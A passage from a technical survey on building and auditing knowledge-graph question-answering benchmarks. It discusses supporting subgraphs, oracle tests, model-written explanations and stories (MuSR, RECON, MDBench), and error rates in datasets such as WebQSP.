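Training on supporting subgraphs made almost no difference for one-hop questions and helped most with long chains, which is consistent with the overlap figures. SubgraphRAG probably gained little because it passes on 200 triples, so ranking some of them too high does little harm. RoG became much more selective, and the share of its retrieved triples that belonged to the supporting subgraph rose from 10% to 24%. Since the training and test questions come from the same pipeline, the retrievers may also have learned some patterns in how GPT-4.1 chooses triples, and the gains could be smaller on questions from other sources.

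Researchers can also use recorded chains to score the route a model takes. In *The Path Matters* (2026), a small language model starts at the seed entity and at each step either follows one of the available links or stops. The model's score is the distance between its path and the recorded one, where 0 means an exact match. A model that went straight from Gregory to "saint" would reach the right answer but deserve its poor path score. A model that went straight from Nieuw-Weerdinge to the Netherlands would also score poorly, but unfairly, because the recorded chain may not be the only good route to the answer.

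This matters when interpreting results like those in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), which compares reasoning models' steps with the recorded hops. On MuSiQue, the larger models fully matched the recorded hops in only 45% to 65% of cases, although they answered correctly relatively often. The gap between correct answers and matching hops was widest for DeepSeek-R1. It may have skipped steps or relied on memory, but it may also have taken valid routes that the dataset does not record.

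### Checking the evidence with an oracle test

Even if the query returns the right triples, the question may be too badly worded to answer from them. An oracle test can catch this. Cattaneo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each candidate test question with its supporting subgraph and required correct answers on both of two tries. If the model failed on the reworded question, they repeated the test with the original wording.

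Of 1,630 candidates, 1,575 passed with the new wording, 47 passed only with the original, and 8 failed with both. Two of the 8 failed because of spelling or exact matching, and the other 6 had ambiguous wording. None failed because of missing evidence. Rewording seems to have caused more failures than the supporting subgraphs did.

The training questions did not go through this test. If they fail with the new wording at the same 3.4% rate as the test candidates, about 1,000 of them have wording that confuses the model. The real number is probably lower because the training questions are simpler.

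Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on KGQAGen-10k, the dataset they made with KGQAGen. GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, failed on 10.38% of the 1,079 test questions even when given the supporting subgraph. The fairest comparison is with the 3.4% for GTSQA, not the 0.5% that failed under both wordings, because the KGQAGen-10k questions had only one wording. The KGQAGen-10k rate is still about three times as high, even though GTSQA required two correct answers.

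Strict string matching explains some of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing, the failure rate fell to 7.78%. If its judgments were correct, about a quarter of the failures were correct answers that were worded differently.

Some of the remaining items are wrong, as were 11 of the 300 that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand. One question asks which artist created a work about the transit of Mercury, but the gold answer is the painting's title, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, so a model that correctly names the painter, Giacomo Balla, is marked wrong.

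The supporting subgraph can also be incomplete. KGQAGen compares the query's results with the answer, but it does not check the triples that GPT-4.1 listed as evidence. When GPT-4o-mini repairs a query, the list of triples stays the same, so the new query may rely on facts missing from the list. SynthKGQA avoids this problem because it discards failed queries and checks the listed triples against the query.

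Finally, the model may answer a sound question incorrectly. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed on 27% of the same questions with the same evidence. Since GPT-4o could answer many of these, most of the difference in failure rates must come from the models. GPT-4o probably made some mistakes too, and running a newer model on the questions it failed would help find them. Removing all of those questions would be a mistake, because it would also remove sound questions that were too hard for GPT-4o.

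If the sample of 300 is representative, wrong items account for at most about half of the failures that remain after lenient matching. The rest would come from incomplete evidence and model errors, in unknown proportions. The estimate is rough because a model can also pass a faulty item by giving the same wrong answer as the benchmark.

Passing an oracle test is only weak evidence that a chain is right. GPT-4o-mini answers 21% of the GTSQA test questions without any evidence, so it could pass some items even if a triple were missing. A supporting subgraph also contains very few possible answers. For example, the LC-QuAD 2.0 question that GPT-4o worded backwards asks which body of water is a tributary of the Los Angeles River. If the evidence includes the fact that the river flows into the Pacific Ocean, a model will probably answer "Pacific Ocean" anyway, and the faulty question will pass.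 Builders could repeat the test with one triple removed at a time to see whether the model needs each fact.

### Explanations in prose

A written explanation is easier to read than a list of triples, and it can show how to combine the facts, which the triples alone do not. *GraphRAG-Bench* (2025) includes expert explanations that set out the concepts behind each question, how they relate and how to use them. Researchers can then compare a model's explanation with the expert's.

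Experts are expensive, so builders often have a language model write the explanations. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), a common method is to generate several explanations and keep those that reach the correct answer. *KG-TRACES* (2025) used Qwen-72B-Instruct to write the reasoning for questions based on Freebase. Evaluators scored a random sample from 0 to 10, and *KG-TRACES* then used the unfiltered set for training.

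Keeping only the explanations that reach the correct answer lets through many with flawed reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels individual reasoning steps, 49.5% of the model-written traces with at least one unfaithful step reached the correct answer.

The problem gets worse with longer chains. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial school maths problems whose every step a program can check. The share of a model's correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems that needed few operations to 31.6% on those that needed the most. If the same is true of factual questions, explanations are least reliable for multi-hop questions, where they are most needed.

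*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports even higher figures, with flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. But the models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the figures come from an automatic score with a fixed cutoff, so they are weak evidence about the best current models.

Counting every wrong step can also exaggerate the problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps lead to the final answer and finds that most of the models' errors do not contribute to it. Often a model tries a wrong approach and then abandons it. Such a trace can still contain a sound argument, but someone would have to remove the false starts before using it as a reference explanation.

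These figures all describe reasoning that models produce while solving problems. There is less evidence on explanations included in a benchmark's data. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some, from a benchmark based on real conversations between ten people and an AI companion. A language model labeled each of 1,533 messages with what the person was referring to and where it had come up, for example in recent messages or much earlier, and gave reasons for the labels.

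Another model judged that 395 of these written reasons, or 26%, did not justify the decision. The researchers read 40 of the 395 and agreed in 34 cases. They also read 50 that the auditing model had accepted and found nothing wrong. About a fifth of the reasons are therefore faulty. The most common error was describing something as missing from the recent messages when it was there. The researchers had the model write each reason together with the decision so that it would not invent a justification afterwards, but this did not prevent the errors.

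By contrast, a separate check turned up disagreements on only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies, the benchmark's equivalent of gold answers. The comparison somewhat favors the replies because Behnam and colleagues report their counts after regenerating 19 replies and removing unsupported parts from another 129. Still, a builder who had checked only the replies would not have known how many of the reasons were wrong.

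Explanations are a weak point even in a benchmark that experts wrote. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the questions, answers and explanations in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They accepted 668 items in the first round. Among the rest, about half of the answers were valid, but more explanations were invalid than valid. Many of the invalid explanations had missing steps or garbled notation rather than false claims. Error rates for the whole exam are probably lower, since these items had already failed the first round. Zhai and colleagues note that the usual scoring ignores the explanations, so a mistake in one does not change any model's score. This may be one reason so many mistakes went unnoticed.

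Automatic checks of individual steps catch real errors but miss many others, so an explanation that passes them may still be unsound. *EngTrace* (2025) tests such checks on engineering problems. An expert reviewed 189 arithmetic errors that a program had flagged in correct answers and confirmed 171 of them. But the arithmetic check and a model's judgement of each step together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers.

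A builder can make explanations easier to check by tying them to the graph. *Med-CRAFT* (2025), a system for building medical question sets, stores the path through the graph with the written steps, and each step should correspond to at least one link or piece of evidence. A program can then look up the fact behind each sentence, but it may still miss a sentence that distorts the fact, for instance by reversing a relation.

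A program can instead compute every step, as in some benchmarks about rules. This keeps the steps consistent, but an error in the program can affect many items. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes such an error in RuleArena, a benchmark that includes tax calculations. The program left out an instruction that one line of the tax form cannot go below zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. The auditors could correct all 27 with one change to the program, whereas with prose explanations someone would have had to reread all 300.

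## Writing documents and stories around the facts

A builder who has the triples, the question and the gold answer may still need a text for the tested model to read. The builder can fill in templates, use existing text, or have a language model write the text. Templates are the most faithful to the triples, and existing text is usually the most natural. Model-written text falls somewhere in between, depending on how tightly the builder controls the writing.

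### Templates, existing text and model-written prose

A template such as "[person] was born in [city]" turns the first triple of the running example into "Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver." The fact can't get lost or distorted. But every other birthplace in the collection appears in the same sentence pattern, so a short program could find the answer by matching words. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) lists several older template-based tests that rule-based programs can solve. Some builders accept this weakness. PhantomWiki, a benchmark about invented people, rejected model-written articles in favor of templates.

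Existing text reads naturally because people wrote it for other people. AntiLeakBench takes its documents from Wikipedia, and the True Detective dataset takes murder mysteries from a puzzle website. But a benchmark builder doesn't know everything these texts contain and can't easily replace them. Sprague and colleagues point out that if models learn to solve the website's mysteries, collecting a new set will be slow and expensive, while a program can generate new stories that require harder reasoning.

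A language model can write thousands of varied documents, as one did for the paired collections of Gu and colleagues. The documents usually preserve the facts if the prose is plain enough. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, gave a model chains of causes and effects and had it write a short narrative from each. Team members who had not seen the chains recovered the correct order from the text alone in 98 of 100 narratives.

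The narratives were very explicit. One reads "The charity fundraiser was made possible because of the successful wine tasting event", which leaves little for the reader to infer. Few real documents are this explicit, so a benchmark made of such sentences is weak evidence of how well a model reads contracts or news reports.

Prose can change how hard an item is even when it states the facts correctly. GPT-4o was worse at identifying which event caused which when narratives presented the same facts in reverse, from the last effect back to the original cause. It often identified whichever event came earlier in the text as the cause.

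### Four ways prose can break an item

Suppose a language model writes one document about Ryan Reynolds and another about Vancouver, and the question is again who the city of his birth is named after. The writing can go wrong in four ways:

- It drops a needed fact. The document about the city says that it is named after "a British naval officer" but never gives the name.
- It adds a fact that creates a second answer. The document mentions that the settlement was called Granville until 1886, after Lord Granville, a British politician. This is true, but now two people have given the city a name, and a model that picks Lord Granville gets no credit.
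- It contradicts the graph. The document about Reynolds says that he was born in Victoria, so a careful reader would answer "Queen Victoria".
- It states the conclusion outright. The document about Reynolds says that he was born in "Vancouver, the city named after George Vancouver". The second document is no longer needed, and the two-hop question has become a matter of reading one sentence.

Dropped facts are easier to catch than contradictions or additions, because the builder has a list of facts and can check that each one is in the text. This check can miss a contradiction, since the text may state the right fact in one place and a conflicting one in another. Additions are probably the hardest to catch, because the builder has no list of what to look for. The builder could extract all the facts from the finished text, add them to the graph and rerun the query to see whether new answers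 appear, but the extraction would also introduce errors.

Testing models on the items won't reliably expose these faults either. A model that has already learned where Reynolds was born may answer "George Vancouver" regardless of what the documents contain.

### MuSR: a mystery built backwards from its solution

Sprague and colleagues developed an early method for having a language model write long stories without losing the facts. Their benchmark, MuSR (Multistep Soft Reasoning), has 756 items, each with a story of up to about 1,000 words: 250 murder mysteries, 256 stories about people moving objects around and 250 about assigning people to tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote all of the stories.

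The method starts from a few invented statements, called gold facts, instead of a public knowledge graph. A program can compute the answer from these facts. In a murder mystery, the program creates two suspects and randomly makes one the murderer. The murderer gets three gold facts: a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets only two of these three kinds of fact, plus a suspicious fact that proves nothing, such as belonging to a gang. The program also picks details like the victim, the weapon and the place, so the stories differ.

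GPT-4 then expands each gold fact into a tree of deductions. It receives a statement and has to supply two facts about the story and one piece of common sense that together imply the statement. It can then expand the new story facts in the same way. One of the examples in *MuSR* is a suspect who has the key to the victim's study. A tree for it could look like this (the details are invented):

```
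The suspect had an opportunity.
    The victim died in a locked study.                    [story]
    The suspect had a key to the study.                   [expanded below]
        The suspect cleaned the house every week.         [story]
        The owner gave the cleaner a key to every room.   [story]
        A key to every room includes one to the study.    [common sense]
    Someone with a key can get into a locked room.        [common sense]
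```

Only the three lines marked "story" go into the text. The reader has to combine them with common sense to infer the opportunity. The reasoning is "soft" because the story doesn't state that the suspect could have entered the study.

Simple checks, called validators, keep GPT-4 from giving the conclusion away. For example, they reject any lower-level deduction that contains the word "motive", so the reader has to infer the motive from what happened. GPT-4 gets up to three tries to produce an acceptable deduction. If all three fail, the program cuts the branch and puts the statement above it into the story unexpanded.

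In the last step, GPT-4 writes one chapter per suspect, using only the facts about that suspect, and the program joins the chapters into a story. When GPT-4 received all the facts at once, it tended to write something closer to a summary and left many of them out.

The other two kinds of story use different rules for the answer. In the object stories, each person has a one-in-three chance of seeing any move that someone else makes. The question is where a given person would look for an object, and the answer is the last place that person saw it. In the task stories, three people have to cover two tasks. The program gives each person a skill level of 0, 1 or 2 for each task, gives each pair a teamwork score, and adds up the relevant numbers for every assignment. The best assignment must beat all others by at least 2 points, so a reader who misjudges one skill by one level because the prose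 is vague will still pick the right assignment.

### Do the chapters and validators help?

Sprague and colleagues tested their method by leaving out parts of it and generating 25 stories of each kind. GPT-4 judged whether each story conveyed the facts in its trees, and also tried to solve it. These are the results for the murder mysteries:

| How GPT-4 wrote the stories | Length in words | Facts conveyed | GPT-4's accuracy |
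|---|---|---|---|
| From a single prompt | 280 | not measured | 76% |
| From a prompt with varied details | 422 | not measured | 60% |
| From trees, without chapters or validators | 428 | 67% | 60% |
| From trees, with chapters | 924 | 93% | 60% |
| From trees, with chapters and validators | 900 | 95% | 84% |

Writing in chapters doubled the length and raised the share of facts conveyed from 67% to 93%. (The text of *MuSR* gives the first figure as 62%.) In the object stories, the share was about the same without chapters (83%) as with them (82%).

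The evidence for the validators is weaker. Sprague and colleagues take the rise in accuracy from 60% to 84% as a sign that the stories became more consistent, since nobody can reliably solve a broken mystery. But the rise is only six stories out of 25, which could be chance. And in the object stories, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 65% to 58% when they added the validators. Accuracy alone can't show whether a low score means that a story is broken or that it is hard.

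In another *MuSR* experiment, GPT-3.5, a weaker model, created 50 murder mysteries. Many of its trees made no sense. In one, the fact that two women were alone in the kitchen at the time of the murder supposedly follows from one of them having life insurance and the other being a police officer. The automatic checks missed this because they look for words and don't test whether a deduction is valid. Yet GPT-4 solved 80% of these mysteries, almost the same share as in the main dataset.

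Human readers provide better evidence. Three people read each of 34 murder mysteries, 34 task stories and 40 object stories, and their majority answer matched the gold answer in 94%, 100% and 95% of them, respectively. This tests the whole item, since a story missing an important fact would probably lead readers to the wrong answer. GPT-4 found only 81% of the facts in the text of the task stories, but the majority answer was still right for every story. Either the missing facts weren't essential, or GPT-4 overlooked some that were there.

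The sample is small, and four of the seven readers helped write *MuSR*. Each murder mystery has only two suspects, so readers can guess right half the time even when the story is broken. They may also have ignored details that didn't fit. In one published mystery, Mackenzie is the murderer and the weapon is a nunchaku that Mackenzie had bought a week earlier. The detective finds it under a layer of dust, which is odd for a new weapon that had just been used. The dust is evidence for the wrong answer, but most readers will still pick Mackenzie because nothing links the other suspect to the weapon.

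### Current scores on MuSR

In 2023 GPT-4 scored well below the human readers on the object stories even with help. Newer models have closed part of that gap. Wang and Zang (2026), in *ABACUS*, tested Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on about 200 stories of each kind:

| Kind of story | GPT-4 (2023), with the rule explained and one solved example | Kimi K3 (2026), with four solved examples | Human majority |
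|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 86.0% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| Object stories | 72.3% | 82.7% | 95.0% |
| Task stories | 88.4% | 86.0% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a model three years newer does no better on two of the three. The prompts may be part of the reason, since GPT-4 was told how to solve each kind of story. Faulty stories could also limit the scores. The human result for the murder mysteries comes from only 34 stories, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%, a range that includes Kimi K3's score.

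In Wang and Zang's main experiment, Kimi K3 looked at 20 solved examples of each kind of story and wrote a program that splits a story into simple questions and combines the answers. A small model, Kev-4B, answered the simple questions. This combination got 94.7% of the task stories right, so nearly all of them must contain enough evidence, and most of Kimi K3's own mistakes on them are probably not caused by faulty stories. It got only 86.7% of the murder mysteries right, which leaves open how many of those are faulty.

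### RECON: code decides, the model only words it

In MuSR, GPT-4 invented most of the evidence as well as the wording. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) gives the model much less freedom. Its benchmark has 1,604 questions about 24 case files on crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. Each file has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and a full-length one consists of about 800 dated entries, such as witness statements and lab reports.

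A program generates each case by applying rules one at a time. Every rule p has a set R of facts that must already be established and a set E of facts that it establishes. The program can apply p only if R is contained in S, the set of all facts established so far. S then becomes S ∪ E. For instance, a rule that produces a fingerprint match might require that the police have collected a mug, and establish that a suspect touched it. Whenever one rule application establishes a fact that another requires, the program records a link between them. These links form a graph of which conclusions depend on which evidence, so nobody has to infer the dependencies from the text afterwards.

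The program computes the answers from this graph. In one case, a detective accidentally smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug, and the question is which conclusion is no longer valid. The program removes the damaged evidence and checks which conclusions no longer have support. The fingerprint match to Marcus Webb, the suspect, is no longer valid. The cyanide finding from the mug is still valid, because smudged fingerprints don't affect a chemical test. Other questions ask for the order of up to ten steps in a chain of evidence, or what would have happened if someone had discovered a fact earlier.

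A language model then writes the entries, one at a time. It receives the date, the author, the type of entry and a list of facts, and is told that "every item must appear; add nothing". It may not make up times, amounts, addresses or quotations, and must describe anything unspecified in general terms, such as "earlier that evening". A program compares the times, names, evidence numbers and key claims in the text with the original fields. If something is missing or wrong, the model writes the entry again.

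These checks mainly target dropped facts and contradictions, so they could still miss a sentence that puts the right names in the wrong roles, such as one saying that George Vancouver was named after the city. The main protection against additions is the instruction itself. A language model also rewords the questions and improves the wrong options, so it could introduce the rewording errors that Cattaneo and colleagues ran into.

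### How well RECON's answers hold up

Moharir and colleagues had engineering students check 200 of the questions, with three students per question. The majority agreed with the gold answer on 173 (86.5%), disagreed on 8 and was unsure about 19. Two other students then independently worked out the answers to the remaining 27, and a third settled any differences. They found that the original students had made mistakes on 20 questions, the other 7 questions were ambiguous, and none of the gold answers were wrong. The researchers reworded the 7 ambiguous questions before testing any models.

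This is good evidence that the program computes its answers correctly, but weaker evidence about the prose. The students read packets averaging 4.3 entries, with just the evidence needed for each question, rather than the full case files. An addition that creates a second answer could be in any of the hundreds of other entries, and Moharir and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out misleading passages there. The packets also showed how the entries depend on each other, so a student could sometimes have found the answer even if the prose was unclear. The students rated only 180 of the 200 questions as faithful to the underlying evidence.

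A second study used harder packets, which averaged 11.6 entries and included some relevant to wrong answers. The students' majority answer was correct on 38 of 60 questions, compared with 28 for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On review, 19 of the 22 misses were the students' errors and 3 were due to ambiguity. The questions are therefore hard for people too, even with most of the file removed.

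### What happens when the prose is removed

RECON keeps the graph behind each case file, so it could also test models with the graph in place of the prose. It did this on the 1,414 questions left after removing those that models could often answer without the file. The best score was 54.6% with the graph, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22.4% with the full prose, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models would probably do better on both.

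The graph isn't shorter than the prose. It actually takes up more tokens. But giving it to a model changes two things at once: the model no longer has to find the evidence in a narrative, and it gets the facts as structured data. Moharir and colleagues therefore also varied the amount of evidence and its form separately. The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Form of the input | Whole case | Only the needed evidence |
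|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Prose | 17.8% | 38.4% |

When the context is prose, removing everything irrelevant raises accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Presenting the same needed evidence as structured data instead of prose adds about 20 more. Moharir and colleagues attribute this second gain to the difficulty of reading a narrative. Some of it surely is, but facts that the language model omitted or stated unclearly while writing would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Even in the easiest condition, the models got 41% of the questions wrong, so much of the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

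The structured data isn't a perfect replacement for the text either. On simple questions about the order of events, the best model did worse with the graph (23.5%) than with the prose (35.3%). Moharir and colleagues explain that the graph leaves out surface details that these questions are about.

### MDBench: one document per table row

Peper, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MDBench*, make a similar comparison with much shorter texts. They start from Wikipedia tables with 5 to 17 rows and have GPT-4o edit each one so that answering a question requires several rows. In one example from their instructions, Belgium has 600 showings and Turkey has 200. Adding a row with 500 more showings in Turkey on a later date changes the answer to "Which country had the most?" from Belgium to Turkey, and a reader now has to add Turkey's two numbers to find it.

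GPT-4o then writes a separate document for each row. Together, the documents are about nine times as long as the table, so most of the text is padding that GPT-4o made up or inferred, and it could easily include extra facts. GPT-4o also sees the whole table while writing each document. If it mentions the total for Turkey in one of them, the reader no longer has to combine information from several documents to find it.

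To filter out bad items, Peper and colleagues have GPT-4o answer each question under three conditions, with extra information such as the original table and the list of edits. They reject the item if any of the three answers differs from the gold answer. Together with some simpler checks, this removes about two-thirds of the items. A trained annotator judged 87% of the remaining items valid. The published benchmark has 300 items that passed the human check and 700 that passed only the automatic ones, so around 90 of the 700 are probably faulty. Some faulty items probably pass because GPT-4o can work out the answer from the list of edits even when a fact is missing from the documents.

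GPT-4o answered 71.2% of the questions correctly from the edited tables and 60.0% from the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about 9 points lower with the documents. As in RECON, the drop reflects both the difficulty of reading the documents and any facts lost or distorted in writing them. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, did slightly better with the documents, perhaps because it is bad at reading tables.

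Some facts may also have been left out of the text. When Peper and colleagues shuffled the documents, GPT-4o's score fell from 59.7% to 53.1%, and they conclude that the questions often depend on the order of the documents. But if a question depends on which row came first, and no document gives a date or a rank, a needed fact is missing from the text and only the order of the files preserves it.

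### How often model-written stories contradict themselves

Studies of fiction give some idea of how many contradictions to expect when nobody checks the writing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini searches each story for passages that contradict each other and quotes both. The models differ widely:

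| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

The true rates are higher than those in the table because the checker misses many errors. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, it found 550. About 88% of the contradictions it reported were real. If it does equally well on natural errors, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table. GPT-4o, which wrote the documents in MDBench, would then average about one contradiction in every seven stories, even though its stories were short.

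Two professional novelists read the same 200 stories and found only 171 of the planted errors. Relying on human readers to approve a benchmark's texts is therefore risky. People are good at following a story but apparently not at noticing inconsistent details, such as a change in a character's age between chapters.

Most of these contradictions wouldn't affect a benchmark item, because no question depends on the contradicted detail. But the most common types concern facts and timelines, which benchmark questions tend to cover. Contradictions about dates and places appear, on average, about 30% of the story's length after the original statement. A model that writes one short entry at a time from a fixed list, as in RECON, has fewer chances to contradict what it wrote earlier, so its error rate is probably lower.

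Rewriting an existing text is closer to what benchmark builders do. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) had models summarise fairy tales and retell them in a modern setting, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes. It flagged a plot hole in 31% of the tales to be summarised and in at least 45% of each model's summaries. For the retellings, it flagged 14% of the original tales and between 27% and 53% of the modern versions.

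The detector is right only about three-quarters of the time on short stories and less often on long ones, so many of the plot holes it reported in the originals are probably false alarms. The increases are more informative, especially for the retellings.

Ahuja and colleagues chose this detector because it did best on FlawedFictions, their own benchmark of stories with deliberate plot holes. To make each story, they split an existing one into three acts, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and pick a fact from the first. A language model rewrites the whole story as if the fact were false, giving A₁′, A₂′ and A₃′. Joining A₁ to A₂′ and A₃′ should produce a story that contradicts its own beginning, but human readers accepted only about 70% of the results that passed automatic filtering as real plot holes.

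One of the summaries shows how omitting a fact can create a contradiction. In the original tale, a dragon's brothers wake it from a year-long sleep, and it chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers, so in its summary the dragon chases the prince when it should still be asleep. A benchmark builder who checked only the facts needed for a question about the prince would not have noticed the omission.

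## Wrong and incomplete answers

A pipeline can produce a wrong gold answer even when every step works as intended. An answer that passes the query check matches the graph but may conflict with the documents the model reads or the facts.

### Correct by the graph, by the context or in the world

A Wikipedia table gives the elevation of Dakar, the capital of Senegal, as 22 metres, while Wikidata gives 10 metres. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, suggest that the two figures may refer to different places in the city. If a benchmark builder takes the gold answer from Wikidata but gives the model the Wikipedia page, a model that answers "22 metres" gets no credit, even though it read the page correctly and the figure may be right for part of the city.

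A query check ensures only that an answer meets the first of these standards, because SPARQL answers a query only from the stored triples, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenSPARQL*. The graph itself can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. The human review of GTSQA by Cattaneo and colleagues had the same limit.

Gaps in Wikidata are common. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, describes a long tail of Wikidata items with little data, as well as systematic gaps. Wei and colleagues give the example of the TV series *Decoupled*. Wikidata has entries for the series and its director, Hardik Mehta, but no link between them, so a query for the director returns nothing. A partial result is more dangerous than an empty one, which a benchmark builder would notice. When Wei and colleagues looked up who starred in *Pirates of the Caribbean*,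 they found seven actors on Wikipedia, but their Wikidata query returned only Johnny Depp.

The effect of a gap in the graph depends on the question. Let G be the facts in the graph and W all the true facts, and suppose everything in G is true. For a question that only follows links, the query's answers on G are a subset of its answers on W, so each answer is true but some may be missing. For questions that count, compare or exclude, a gap can make the answer itself false. A query that counted the stars of *Pirates of the Caribbean* from the result above would return 1, which is false.

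According to *WiDiff* (2026), a study of Wikidata's edit history, Wikidata deliberately keeps statements that used to be true, and a rank (preferred, normal or deprecated) can mark which value is current. A simple query returns both the old and new values if nobody has marked the new one as preferred, and only the old value if nobody has entered the new one. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) audited test questions taken from Wikidata and found that about 75% of those about headquarters had outdated answers.

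The text can also be the older source. A Wikipedia table put the finale of the series *Designated Survivor* on 16 May 2018, which was correct when people expected the show to end after two seasons. Wikidata had the actual date, 7 June 2019.

Some knowledge-graph entries were wrong from the start. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirmed that parts of Wikidata put entities in the wrong class or link classes too broadly. Li found entries for sculptures that named the foundry, rather than the sculptor, as the creator.

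It is hard to measure how often graph and text disagree. Wei and colleagues took 2,870 questions with answers from Wikipedia tables and had language models translate each into a query on Wikidata. With the best model, 61.4% of the results did not fully match the Wikipedia answer. But most of these, 38.7% of all results, are in a category that mixes real conflicts with queries about the wrong entity or relation. In the other 22.7%, one source was usually more detailed, as when a table gave 1981 as the year of *Chariots of Fire* and Wikidata listed six release dates.

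### An audit of 16 datasets

Zhang and colleagues applied the third standard, truth in the world, to 16 datasets of questions over knowledge graphs. Two annotators experienced in the field reviewed each sampled item independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They report an average correctness of 57% over more than 1,000 items.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is the range that sampling error alone would allow, at the usual 95% level.

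| Dataset | Items checked | Correct | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% | 42–62% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 60 | 38.3% | 26–51% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% | 18–42% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | 60 | 45% | 32–58% |
| MetaQA (films) | 60 | 20% | 10–30% |
| FreebaseQA (trivia) | 60 | 98.7% | 91–100% |

Scores for the remaining datasets ranged from 43% to 72%. FreebaseQA stands out because it consists of simple trivia questions that people had already written and answered.

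Zhang and colleagues found several kinds of error:

| Error | Question | Recorded answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? | 2005 | This is a year, not a place |
| Outdated | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete | The British coat of arms has which heraldic supporters included? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
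| Ambiguous | What does George Wilson do for a living? | American football player | Several well-known people and characters have this name |
| Unanswerable | Which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband"? | Brad Pitt | No such book exists |

The last question is from ComplexWebQuestions and shows how merging can go wrong. It was probably meant to ask for the husband of the author of *Notes from My Travels*, Angelina Jolie. Brad Pitt would be a correct answer to that question, but the wording no longer has that meaning.

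Dynamic-KGQA also has such faults, even though a language model wrote its questions. One question asks for an American professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked in the city where Charles V. Bardeen died. That city is Madison, so the condition excludes almost nobody, but the dataset accepts only E. Ray Stevens. The model wrote each question from a small piece of the graph, and a condition that fits only one person in that piece may fit hundreds of people outside it.

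Faults also spread from one dataset to the next, as they did from WebQSP to ComplexWebQuestions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same pattern in other fields, where errors in a set of school maths problems reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

### How far to trust the audit

For a share p measured on n items, the margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 items and p near one half, this is 13 percentage points. The audit can't show whether Dynamic-KGQA is better or worse than WebQSP, but it does show that both have a serious problem, since even at the top of each range, more than a third of the items are faulty.

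The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The rows of the full table average 55.9%, not the published 57%, and the average falls to 54.4% if every item counts equally. MetaQA's correctness is 20% in the table and 25% in the text. FreebaseQA's 98.67% can't come from 60 items, because 59 out of 60 is 98.33%. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but the figures are not accurate to the number of decimal places given.

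A bigger uncertainty is what counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates to poor questions as well as inaccurate answers, and the table does not separate the two. Although 48% of the WebQSP items are faulty, a smaller share may have a wrong gold answer. The annotators were also sometimes strict. For example, they faulted FreebaseQA for accepting only "pungency" as what Scoville units measure, because "spiciness" would do as well.

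They also made mistakes in assessing two items, though both items are still faulty. WebQSP gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, and they correct it to 1995. Jordan returned again in 2001, so the corrected answer is incomplete. They also reject a GrailQA question partly because a time zone 12.75 hours ahead of UTC is not standard, but the Chatham Islands in New Zealand use that offset.

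Outdated answers can still work for testing some systems. Humala was president when researchers collected the WebQuestions data in 2013, and the old copies of Freebase that people use for testing presumably still list him as president. A system that searches such a copy and answers "Ollanta Humala" has done what the test requires. The audit correctly calls this answer false, and the item doesn't work for testing a chatbot that answers from memory or from the web.

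### Why KGQAGen-10k did better

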